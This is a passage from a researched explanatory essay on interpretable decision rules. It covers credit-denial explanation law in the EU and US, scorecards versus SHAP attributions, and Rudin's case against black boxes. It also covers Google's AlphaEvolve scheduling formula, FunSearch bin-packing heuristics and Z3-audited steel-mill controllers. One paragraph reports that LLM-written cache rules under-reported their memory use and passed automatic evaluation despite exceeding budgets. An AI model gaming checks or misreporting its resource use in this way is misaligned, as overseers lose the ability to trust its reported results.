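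The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the assessment behind the refusal.

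That court's expert thought CK needed to see her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU required the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but the complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The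 judges found an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake incompatible with the GDPR.

Credit agencies could once argue that they only supply a score and that the lender makes the decision. The same court largely ruled out this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which treats the score itself as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a later case lost by an agency that had denied making automated decisions at all.

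The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Article 13 requires the company that builds such a system to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. Article 86 lets the applicant demand that the lender give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a score. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, according to the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the view that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

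An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start of Article 13 for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian consumer guide from before the amendment, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, and the amendment doesn't list that article among the postponed provisions. However, the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the amendment does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A borrower who invoked Article 86 today would probably first have to argue that credit models already legally count as high-risk. Systems in use before the new date also stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, so an old scoring model could remain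 exempt for years.

In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a separate set of amendments that would cover the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses an application must state the specific, principal reasons. This duty predates machine learning in lending by decades. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the regulation's requirement that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

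The official guidance on how lenders using complex models must give reasons for adverse decisions has changed repeatedly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular in 2022, and in 2023 it added that these lenders often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling such withdrawals "not necessarily final", though its staff should no longer enforce or rely on the documents. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that on 5 May 2026 the agency issued a new circular with much the same message, that lenders using machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific,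 accurate reasons.

The duty to give reasons remained in force throughout, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to that duty. One removed the "effects test", which concerned policies that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. This probably makes individual reasons more important, since they are one of the remaining ways to notice that a model relies on something it shouldn't.

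The advocacy group Better Markets complains that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

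### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

Lenders have long used point scores. A small invented one might look like this, with approval at 60 points or more.

| Factor | Full points | Some points | No points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | none: 30 | one: 15 | two or more: 0 |
| Share of card limit in use | under 30%: 25 | 30–70%: 15 | over 70%: 0 |
| Age of oldest account | over 5 years: 20 | 2–5 years: 10 | under 2 years: 0 |
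| Credit applications, past six months | none or one: 15 | two or three: 5 | four or more: 0 |

Anna has missed one payment, owes €4,000 on a card with a €5,000 limit, opened her oldest account six years ago and has recently applied for credit twice. She gets 15 + 0 + 20 + 5 = 40 points, and the lender refuses her.

The reasons for Anna's refusal, in order of points lost, are her credit card use (25), the missed payment (15) and the applications (10). The scorecard also provides the information the CJEU suggested. If Anna had used less than 30% of her limit, she would have had 65 points and got the loan, but without the missed payment she would have had 55 and still been refused.

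The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of repayment. Suppose the lender scales the scorecard so that every 20 points double those odds, and that 20 applicants with 60 points repay for every one who defaults. At 40 points the odds are 10 to 1, so Anna's estimated risk of default is 1 in 11, or about 9%, compared with just under 5% at the cut-off. The scorecard also provides a small guarantee that points never fall when credit card use or missed payments go down, so paying off debt can't hurt an applicant's score on those lines.

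Even with a scorecard, the order of the reasons depends on what the applicant is compared with. A lender can measure from full points, but the official commentary on Regulation B also accepts comparison with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who just passed average 25 points for missed payments and 15 for card use, while all applicants average 26 and 10. Anna trails those who just passed by 10 points for missed payments and 15 for card use, so card use is listed first. If she is compared with all applicants, the gaps are 11 and 10, and the missed payment is listed first. Anyone who has the scorecard and the averages can still check which comparison the lender made.

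### Producing reasons for a black box

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names XGBoost as one of the best-performing black-box methods in the field. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. A person can follow any one tree, but can't work out what a factor such as card use contributes across all of them. The built-in "gain" measure ranks factors by how much they improve the model overall. That ranking is the same for every applicant, so it can't explain why the lender refused a particular one.

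Lenders therefore add a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which the Madrid heating researchers also used. To see how it works, suppose that a trained model estimates default risk as follows:

- It starts at 4%.
- It adds 12 percentage points if the applicant has missed a payment or uses over 70% of the card limit. Having both problems adds no more than having one.
- It adds 5 points for two or more recent applications.

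Anna, a credit applicant, has an estimated risk of 21%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The lender sees only the output of hundreds of decision trees.

A simple attribution method resets one factor at a time and reruns the model. Removing Anna's missed payment leaves her risk at 21%, because her card use triggers the same 12 points. Lowering her card use also leaves it at 21%, because the missed payment still triggers them. Removing her recent applications lowers it to 16%, so by this method the applications are the only reason.

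SHAP begins with a reference applicant, here someone with none of these problems and a risk of 4%. It switches on Anna's factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each adds:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of factors, the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of factors already switched on before factor i, and v is the model's output. With three factors there are six orders. The missed payment comes before card use in three of them and adds 12 points each time. In the other three it adds nothing, so its average is 6. Card use also gets 6, and the applications always add 5. The total is 17, exactly the gap between 4% and 21%. (With twenty factors there would be over two quintillion orders, so lenders use a faster variant designed for trees.)

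SHAP thus puts the missed payment and card use first, while the simpler method gives them no weight. Both results are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things about a model in which two problems overlap. SHAP's result can also change with the choice of reference applicant. If that applicant also has high card use, the starting risk is 16%, and the applications account for the whole difference.

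Anna can't tell from either list what to do to get the loan. If she had no recent applications, her risk would be 16%, and the lender would still refuse her. It would also refuse her if she fixed only the missed payment or only the card use. Fixing both would lower her risk to 9%, and she would get the loan.

A scorecard avoids this particular conflict because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. Once the lender chooses a reference applicant, the two methods give the same answer.

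### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin argued that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. An explanation simple enough to read can't match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong for some people, and a borrower can't tell whether they are one of them. Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable from the start.

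The obvious objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that for many problems a large number of different models do about equally well. In symbols, if L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the set of good models is

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

for some small tolerance ε. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it will often contain a simple model.

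This seems plausible for credit, because many people default when they lose a job or fall ill after borrowing, which no application form records. That limits every model to about the same accuracy, and many different models may reach that limit. The three lines equivalent to Anna's black box are a small example, since they reproduce the trees exactly and anyone can read them. The lender could also use them to give her a better explanation than either attribution method does, namely that she had two problems and either would have been enough for a refusal.

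A large set of good models doesn't always include a simple one, and searching for one can take a lot of work. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants can disagree about as many as 40% of them. If a lender picks one of two equally accurate models, some applicants will be refused only because of that choice, and no explanation of the chosen model will include that reason.

### What simplicity costs on credit data

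*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes scorecards based on logistic regression as still the default in regulated retail lending. Its accuracy baseline is a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who compared 41 methods on several credit datasets and found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points. AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

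That drawback counts against the idea that the traditional scorecard is always as good, but logistic regression isn't the only interpretable option. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the results, much like a scorecard with very fine bands. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and its explanations of individual predictions as exact. This claim is general, so a lender would still have to test it on its own borrowers.

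The evidence for hybrid models is more specific to lending. Dumitrescu and colleagues (2022) developed penalised logistic tree regression, which adds short rules from decision trees to a logistic regression as extra terms. Anna's "missed payment or high card use" could be one such term. On four sets of credit data, the method predicted default better than ordinary logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest, a common kind of ensemble. Much of the gap that Lessmann and colleagues found may therefore come from treating each factor in isolation rather than from keeping the model readable. But a hybrid with hundreds of extra terms would be as hard to understand as the Pittsburgh heating tree, so Rudin's argument works only if a few terms are enough.

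Any remaining gap matters to borrowers as well as banks. People with short credit histories score poorly on Anna's scorecard, which gives up to 20 points for an old account. A model that uses more information might identify some who would repay. Someone who gets a loan only because the lender uses a black box may reasonably prefer that to a refusal with a clear explanation.

### Disclosure without a ban

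The law allows that choice. Rudin has suggested barring black boxes from some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but the CJEU imposed no such condition. A lender can also explain a black box without any attribution method, by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model. "With no missed payment and card use below 70%, we would have approved you" is an exact statement about the model, however many trees it contains, and is close to what the judges suggested. The American duty is harder to meet this way because US law requires the principal reasons for a refusal, and a list of changes that would have reversed the refusal doesn't rank those reasons.

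Lenders also worry that applicants will game a score they can see. If another bank gives Anna a second card with a €10,000 limit, her €4,000 debt falls from 80% of her total limit to 27%. The card application is her third, which still earns 5 points. Her score rises from 40 to 65 and the lender approves her, although she owes as much as before.

This is a good reason to choose factors carefully. A scorecard line that compared debt with income would be harder to manipulate, because the only easy way to improve it would be to repay some debt. It is a weaker reason to prefer a black box, since telling Anna exactly what would have changed the decision gives her the same hint about her card use. The law also doesn't force lenders to publish their scorecards. American lenders must give reasons but don't have to disclose point values, and a European lender that considers its thresholds a trade secret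 can ask a regulator or court to decide how much the applicant sees.

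## Google's data-centre scheduler: a formula instead of a neural network

When Google improved the system that chooses which of its machines runs a given piece of software, it preferred a short formula to a neural network. No law requires Google to explain these choices. Its own engineers wanted a structured policy, since they have to keep the system running and fix it when something goes wrong.

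### Borg and stranded resources

Google's Borg system starts and manages software across the company's data centres. It handles machines in groups called cells. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, put the median cell at about 10,000 machines.

Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity and memory. Suppose a machine has 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, and Borg assigns it four jobs that need 2 cores and 16 GB each. The memory is now full, so the other 8 cores sit idle until a job finishes. Engineers call these leftovers *stranded resources*. Memory can be stranded in the same way if jobs use all the cores first.

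To place a job, Borg finds the machines that meet the job's requirements and have enough resources, then scores each one and picks the best. Google's engineers had worked on the scoring for years. Their original method spread jobs across all the machines, which left room for sudden peaks but made it hard to place very large jobs. Filling each machine as tightly as possible caused trouble whenever someone had underestimated what a job needed. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid designed to reduce stranding, which happens when some of a machine's resources can't be used because another has run out. The hybrid packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently than tight filling.

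### How AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the Google DeepMind system that found the new scoring rule. AlphaEvolve uses large language models to rewrite a program over and over, and keeps the versions that score well. It works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any version of the program into a score.
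2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new version goes into the database, where it can serve as a starting point for later ones.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the weights of a network, whereas this loop changes the text of a program, so the result is ordinary code.

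For Borg, the search started from the scoring rule then in use and tested candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, which replayed historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. The winning rule also beat the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. This is equivalent to 70 extra machines in a cell of 10,000. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported that the rule had been in production for over a year.

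### Reading the formula

Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the highest score is the best. Take a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, and three machines that could run it:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
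| B | 4 | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| C | 8 | 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The last two terms reward balance. Their sum is 2 when the job takes equal fractions of both resources, and it grows as the fractions move apart. Machine C does badly because the job would leave it with 4 cores and 112 GB, and much of that memory could be stranded.

The formula measures balance relative to the job, so it doesn't penalise a machine just for having uneven resources left. If a later job needs 1 core and 28 GB, it would take a quarter of each resource left on machine C, and C would score −2.5 for that job. Jobs that need cores and memory in that ratio would use up both together.

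The first two terms favour machines with more free capacity. Machine B therefore scores lower than A, even though the job would fill B exactly and strand nothing. A large enough machine can outscore an exact fit even when the job would use unequal shares of its free cores and memory. For example, if the job would take 1% of the free cores and 3% of the free memory, the score is about −3.37.

It isn't obvious why this preference helps, because Verma and colleagues reported that spreading jobs out had made large ones harder to place, and these two terms tend to spread jobs out. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but don't explain why roominess helps with those workloads. An engineer can predict every score, but has to rely on the simulator and the fleet measurements for part of its justification.

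The code misleadingly names the two fractions `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. "Residual" normally means what is left over, but these are the shares that the job would take. Someone who trusted the names would conclude that the formula prefers machines with little left over, which would be tight packing, the opposite of what the rule does. Readers can check the formula for such problems, which they could not do with the weights of a neural network. A careful reader will notice the misleading names, because the definitions are in the same few lines, and may also notice that the formula divides by both fractions and so has no value for a job that requests no processor capacity.

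### Safety from limiting the choice

Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". Borg checks feasibility first, so the formula only ranks machines that can run the job. If an engineer dropped the minus sign, Borg would always pick the worst-suited of these machines and waste a lot of capacity, but every job would still go to a machine that could run it.

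This guarantee takes much less work to establish than the ones for heaters and aircraft, where a proof has to cover the policy's outputs and often the physics as well. It depends only on the feasibility check being correct, so nobody needs to analyse the formula. The check resembles a shield, except that it removes bad options before the policy chooses instead of overriding a bad choice afterwards.

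A neural network that scored the same list of machines would be just as safe, and its decisions would be correct in exactly the same sense, even if it were completely opaque. The safety argument is therefore a reason to limit what a policy may decide, but not a reason to prefer a formula to a network.

The guarantee is also fairly narrow. It doesn't cover efficiency, and a poor ranking could still interrupt other people's work because, in the 2015 description, the machines that "can" run a job include some where Borg would first have to stop less important jobs.

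It also assumes that the generated code does nothing except return a score. *Vulcan* (2025) reports an experiment in which that assumption failed. A language model wrote fifty rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data. The best appeared to improve on a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%. But all fifty under-reported their memory use and so exceeded their budget, and some that passed the automatic evaluation had memory-safety bugs. The Borg formula does arithmetic on four numbers, which leaves little room for errors of this kind.

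Google used AlphaEvolve on other parts of its infrastructure, and how much checking the results needed depended on what the system could change. One task was to choose how to cut a large matrix multiplication into pieces. This choice affects speed but not the answer, so the result was also correct by construction. The multiplication code ran 23% faster on average. In another task, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that does the calculation itself. The team compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. For some generated code, software can prove this automatically, as in the steel-rolling case below.

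### Google's reasons, and the missing comparison

Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. They write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and offered "clear advantages in interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment".

If Borg places a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can recompute the formula's scores by hand and see which term was responsible. Engineers can deploy the formula by replacing one small function. The formula doesn't make the whole scheduler predictable, though, because Borg weighs its score against other objectives. In 2015 these included spreading jobs across machines that are unlikely to fail together and choosing machines that already had the necessary files.

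The performance claim is harder to assess because Google published no figures for the neural network. Outsiders can't tell how close its performance was to the formula's or how much effort went into it. Since the formula was better on both performance and readability, the case also doesn't show how much capacity Google would have given up for a readable rule. A network that recovered more capacity than the formula, such as 1% of the fleet's, would have tested this.

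Google doesn't always insist on designs that make intuitive sense. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, chief scientist Jeff Dean says a circuit design from the system was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the company's next AI chips. Engineers can check whether a surprising circuit computes the right function, but no comparable check can establish that a scheduling rule will suit next year's jobs. That may be one reason to want a scheduling rule that people can follow.

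### Two rules that experts tried to understand

The Borg formula is short enough to work through in a few minutes, but code from this kind of search isn't always so easy to follow. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, also evolved programs with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and applied it to several problems, including *online bin packing*, a simpler version of Borg's task with one resource instead of two. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible.

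Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote in the *FunSearch* announcement that the system "isn't a black box" because its programs show how they reach their solutions. They also argued that its code was easier to inspect and deploy than a neural network. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked with the team on a different problem, said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested the interpretability claim on the bin-packing rules. Both research scheduling, so they were about as well qualified as anyone to read the code.

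The rule called c12 is for items between 20 and 100 units and bins that hold 150. A bin's score depends only on the gap, the space that would remain after the item went in. Gaps of up to 7 score between 1 and 4, with tighter fits scoring higher. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the rule never chooses a bin that would have a gap of 8 to 21. Removing five of the eleven branches in the code would not change any decision.

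The simple rule that remains puts an item in a bin that would have 7 or fewer units left, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one. If an item of size 50 arrives and the only open bin has 65 units free, c12 opens a new bin even though the item would fit, because no item is smaller than 20 and the remaining 15 units would stay empty for good. Waiting for a better match helps only if many more items are coming. On sequences of 500 items, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit, the standard rule that always picks the tightest bin, but Best Fit did better with fewer than 90 items. The two researchers' simplified version used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of tests and never differed by more than one.

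The rule c14 is shorter and much harder to understand. FunSearch evolved it for bins that hold 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that here has an average of about 40. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it computes

(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

and makes the result negative unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin's final score thus depends partly on which bin happens to be its neighbour. Here is what c14 does with an item of size 40 and the same three bins in two different orders:

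| Free space, in list order | Scores before subtracting | Final scores | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | the one with 70 free |
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | the empty one |

This arithmetic is simple, but it gives little idea of how the rule behaves over thousands of items. Herrmann and Pallez therefore stopped analysing the code and ran experiments. They fed 50,000 items to c14 and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which always picks the emptiest open bin. After several attempts, they found that c14 approximately does the following. It uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest open bin if that bin would have more than about 21 units left, and otherwise a new bin. The number 21 appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that a complete black box would have required the same kind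 of analysis.

In the terms used here, c14 is readable but not interpretable. This judgement isn't entirely clear-cut. A few months earlier, in the slides for their talk *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), the same researchers had granted that such rules are interpretable with the help of human experts, though "not that easily".

Once they understood both rules, they wrote a better one with two adjustable numbers: how tight a fit has to be, and how much space a bin must otherwise have left. With suitable settings, it beat c12 by 0.71% and c14 by 0.12% on the data for which FunSearch had evolved them. Finding the settings took minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that knowing something better than Best Fit existed probably helped, so FunSearch's rules were useful even where the code explained little.

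A search that rewards only performance won't necessarily produce a formula this simple, so people who want simple programs generally have to select for them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how players behave in a repeated game, then studied the simplest programs that fitted the data well instead of the most accurate ones. The search itself can also be hard to follow. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes existing systems of this kind as black boxes for the experts who use them, and reports that eight such experts had trouble understanding and steering the process.

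### Rules that work only at home

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well evolved bin-packing rules generalise. They ran five of them, including c12 and c14, against five traditional rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first overall and c12 second. c14 came last, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6% more for Best Fit.

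With 5,000 items from the distribution it evolved for, c14 exceeded the minimum by only 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for Best Fit. Sim and colleagues also tried adjusting the constants in all five evolved rules. For one they found no better settings, and for the other four the average results changed by at most 2.5%. They suggest that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help. *MOSAIC* (2026), which presents a more recent system for evolving such rules, still cites this finding as a problem to solve.

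Understanding a rule makes some of these failures predictable. Someone who knows that c12 relies on there being no small items can tell that it will waste space when small items are common. c14's failures can't be predicted this way. Its formula adds terms that scale differently, so even measuring the same items in different units could change its decisions. The Borg formula uses only fractions, so its decisions don't depend on whether engineers count memory in gigabytes or megabytes. But it too evolved for one company's workloads, and engineers can't tell from the formula how far those could change before it stopped being a good choice.

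A policy that performs well on average can also fail on part of its intended workload. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used language models to write rules for admitting requests to a busy AI server. Rules selected for average performance beat first come, first served by about 30%, but did worse on 7.5% of request sequences. Reading the code helped explain why. The rules turned down low-value requests on the assumption that better ones would come later, and in short sequences those never arrived.

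Karimi and colleagues then changed how the search scored candidate rules. They ran each candidate and the existing rule on the same workloads, and scored the candidate by its average result in the 5% of cases where it compared worst. The new rules did worse than first come, first served in fewer than 0.01% of sequences, although the average gain fell to 12.3%. The same method improved both the average and the worst cases on data from Microsoft's cloud, where the task was much like Borg's, with both processors and memory to fill. All five rules it produced there received a statistical certificate, with 99% confidence, that they improved on the existing rule in both respects. Each certificate is based on about 28,000 test workloads and applies only to workloads of the same kind.

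Google's 0.7% is an average over the whole fleet. The company hasn't published a breakdown by cell, so the formula may strand more resources than the old rule in some cells.

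## Steel rolling: controllers written by a language model and checked by proof

A hot-rolling mill squeezes a heated slab of steel between rollers repeatedly until it is thin enough. In *LLM-Driven Heuristic Synthesis for Industrial Process Control*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated mill, much as AlphaEvolve wrote Google's scheduling formula. They wanted readable programs because an engineer can't tell by inspection why a neural network produced a particular action. They also built an audit tool that tries to prove properties of each program.

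### The simulated mill

Before each pass, the controller sets how much thickness to remove (up to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), how long to wait, and how fast to turn the rollers. Its inputs are ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel, which affects its strength), the target for each, and the force and torque on the mill. A standard job reduces a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm thick while it cools from about 1,100 °C to 900 °C and its grains shrink from 200 to 12 micrometres. The job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

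The simulator also supplies a *mask*, which lists the reductions the controller may choose from. It leaves out any reduction greater than the mill's limit, 70% of the current thickness, or the thickness still to be removed.

The controller loses 5 points for each pass, so finishing quickly helps its score. It earns points for using the mill's capacity and for progress on grain size, and up to 25 more each for ending at the right grain size and the right temperature. The score includes no penalty for overloading the mill.

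### Writing and refining the controllers

The language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs) first proposes three strategies in plain language and picks one. It then writes that strategy as a Python function, with up to three attempts to repair code that crashes. The simulator runs the function on eight jobs and returns a score breakdown for each, which can show, for example, that every job is losing points on temperature. In the next round, the model usually adjusts the best controller so far. After several rounds without improvement, the prompt calls for a fundamentally different approach, but this rarely helps. In one run, all four of these fresh starts scored between −79 and −88.

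The best controller from 52 runs averaged 55.5 points on the eight jobs, compared with 41.0 for a hand-written baseline. The baseline removes 80% of the mill's limit on each pass until the slab is close to its target, always waits ten seconds, and sets the speed from the temperature. On 81 jobs that the search had not used, the controller scored 60.9 and the baseline 46.7. Most of the improvement came from temperature, where the average final error fell from 38.8 degrees to 7.7.

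Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is deliberately simple and that a more careful one could narrow the gap. The search was also unreliable. Half the runs never got above 33.5, well below the baseline, so someone who ran it once would probably have done better with the three hand-written rules.

The best controller also exceeded the force and torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the baseline. Its code slows the rollers when the force exceeds 70% of the limit, but it uses the force reading from the previous pass, so it may react too late. The scoring did not penalize overloading, so the search did little to favor controllers that avoided it.

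### Proving a property for every input

The audit tool uses Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver from Microsoft. Like Reluplex, the solver used on the collision-avoidance networks, Z3 searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The "theories" are its built-in rules for arithmetic and other areas of mathematics.

The most important requirement in rolling is never to go below the target thickness, because nobody can make a slab thicker again. Take a simplified version of the baseline:

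- If more thickness remains to be removed than the mill's limit, remove 80% of the limit.
- Otherwise, remove everything that remains.

Let h be the current thickness, t the target, L the mill's limit and r the reduction, all in millimetres. The tool turns the program into constraints and adds one that describes a violation:

1. h is between 5 and 110, t between 5 and 15, and L between 20 and 50.
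2. Either h − t > L and r = 0.8L, or h − t ≤ L and r = h − t.
3. r > h − t.

The third line is the condition that the controller removes too much. The solver searches for values that fit all three lines. In the first case, r is less than L, and L is less than h − t, so r can't be greater than h − t. In the second case, r equals h − t, so it can't be greater either. Therefore no values fit all three lines, which proves the property for every thickness in the range.

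Suppose the programmer had mistakenly made the first rule apply whenever more than *half* the limit remained. The proof would then fail, and the solver would give the engineer a specific case to look at, such as h = 22, t = 10 and L = 20. Only 12 mm should come off, but the rule removes 16 mm and leaves a slab 6 mm thick.

This program has only two cases to check, whereas Reluplex may have to split hundreds of neurons.

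Some properties compare two situations, such as the requirement that a thicker slab get at least as large a reduction. To check this, the tool translates the program twice, sets every input equal except the thickness, and has the solver search for a pair in which the thicker slab gets the smaller reduction. The simplified baseline fails this check. With a limit of 20 mm and a target of 10 mm, it removes 20 mm from a 30 mm slab but only 16 mm from a 31 mm slab. This behaviour is sensible, so an engineer still has to decide whether a violation matters. The study lists this property only as a warning.

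### The audit of 174 controllers

Siboni and colleagues audited 174 controllers against eleven specifications, three of which concern safety. The reduction must not take the slab below its target, exceed the mill's limit, or be negative. Z3 proved all three for every controller.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the proofs rest on the mask. The tool assumes that the controller picks a reduction from the mask, then shows that every reduction in the mask satisfies the three properties. For the target thickness, the mask guarantees r ≤ h − t and a violation requires r > h − t, so the two conditions contradict each other regardless of the controller's code. Separate checks, including random tests, are used to determine whether the controller stays within the mask. A neural network choosing from the same mask would get the same guarantee, as with the feasibility check in Google's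 scheduler.

The other specifications are more informative about the programs themselves. They require, for instance, that the speed fall as the force rises, or that a small change in the input not cause a jump in the output. Z3 proved some of these for some controllers. Often it couldn't, because the tool has no translation for certain operations on lists of numbers. In those cases, the tool ran the controller on 207 inputs instead, 200 of them random. This is enough for a requirement like "the reduction varies with thickness", which two inputs with different outputs can prove. It can't prove that the output never jumps, because it checks only a sample of the possible inputs.

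### What the specifications left out

In one case the best controller rolled a slab down to 5.400015 mm and then stalled because of a floating-point margin. Rounding error can put a value that should equal a threshold slightly above or below it. In Python, for example, 10.1 − 10 comes out slightly below 0.1. A controller that rounded this result down to the nearest 0.1 mm step would choose a reduction of zero on that pass and every later one.

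The audit missed the stall because no specification required progress. A controller that always chose a reduction of zero would satisfy all three safety properties, since it would never make the slab too thin. One more line in the specification would have caught the stall, for example by requiring a reduction above zero whenever the slab is too thick and the mask allows one.

Each pass deducts 5 points, so stalls lower the score substantially, and the best controller did badly on some unfamiliar jobs. On six jobs with unusually thin targets, between 2 and 4 mm, it averaged −17.2 points, compared with 33.1 for the baseline. On six jobs with an unusually low limit on each reduction, it beat the baseline by 84.5 to 32.5. A simple precaution is to keep several controllers, run each in the simulator before a job, and use whichever does best. With four controllers, this raised the average for the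 thin targets to 49.1, though the method's reliability depends on how closely the simulator matches the mill.

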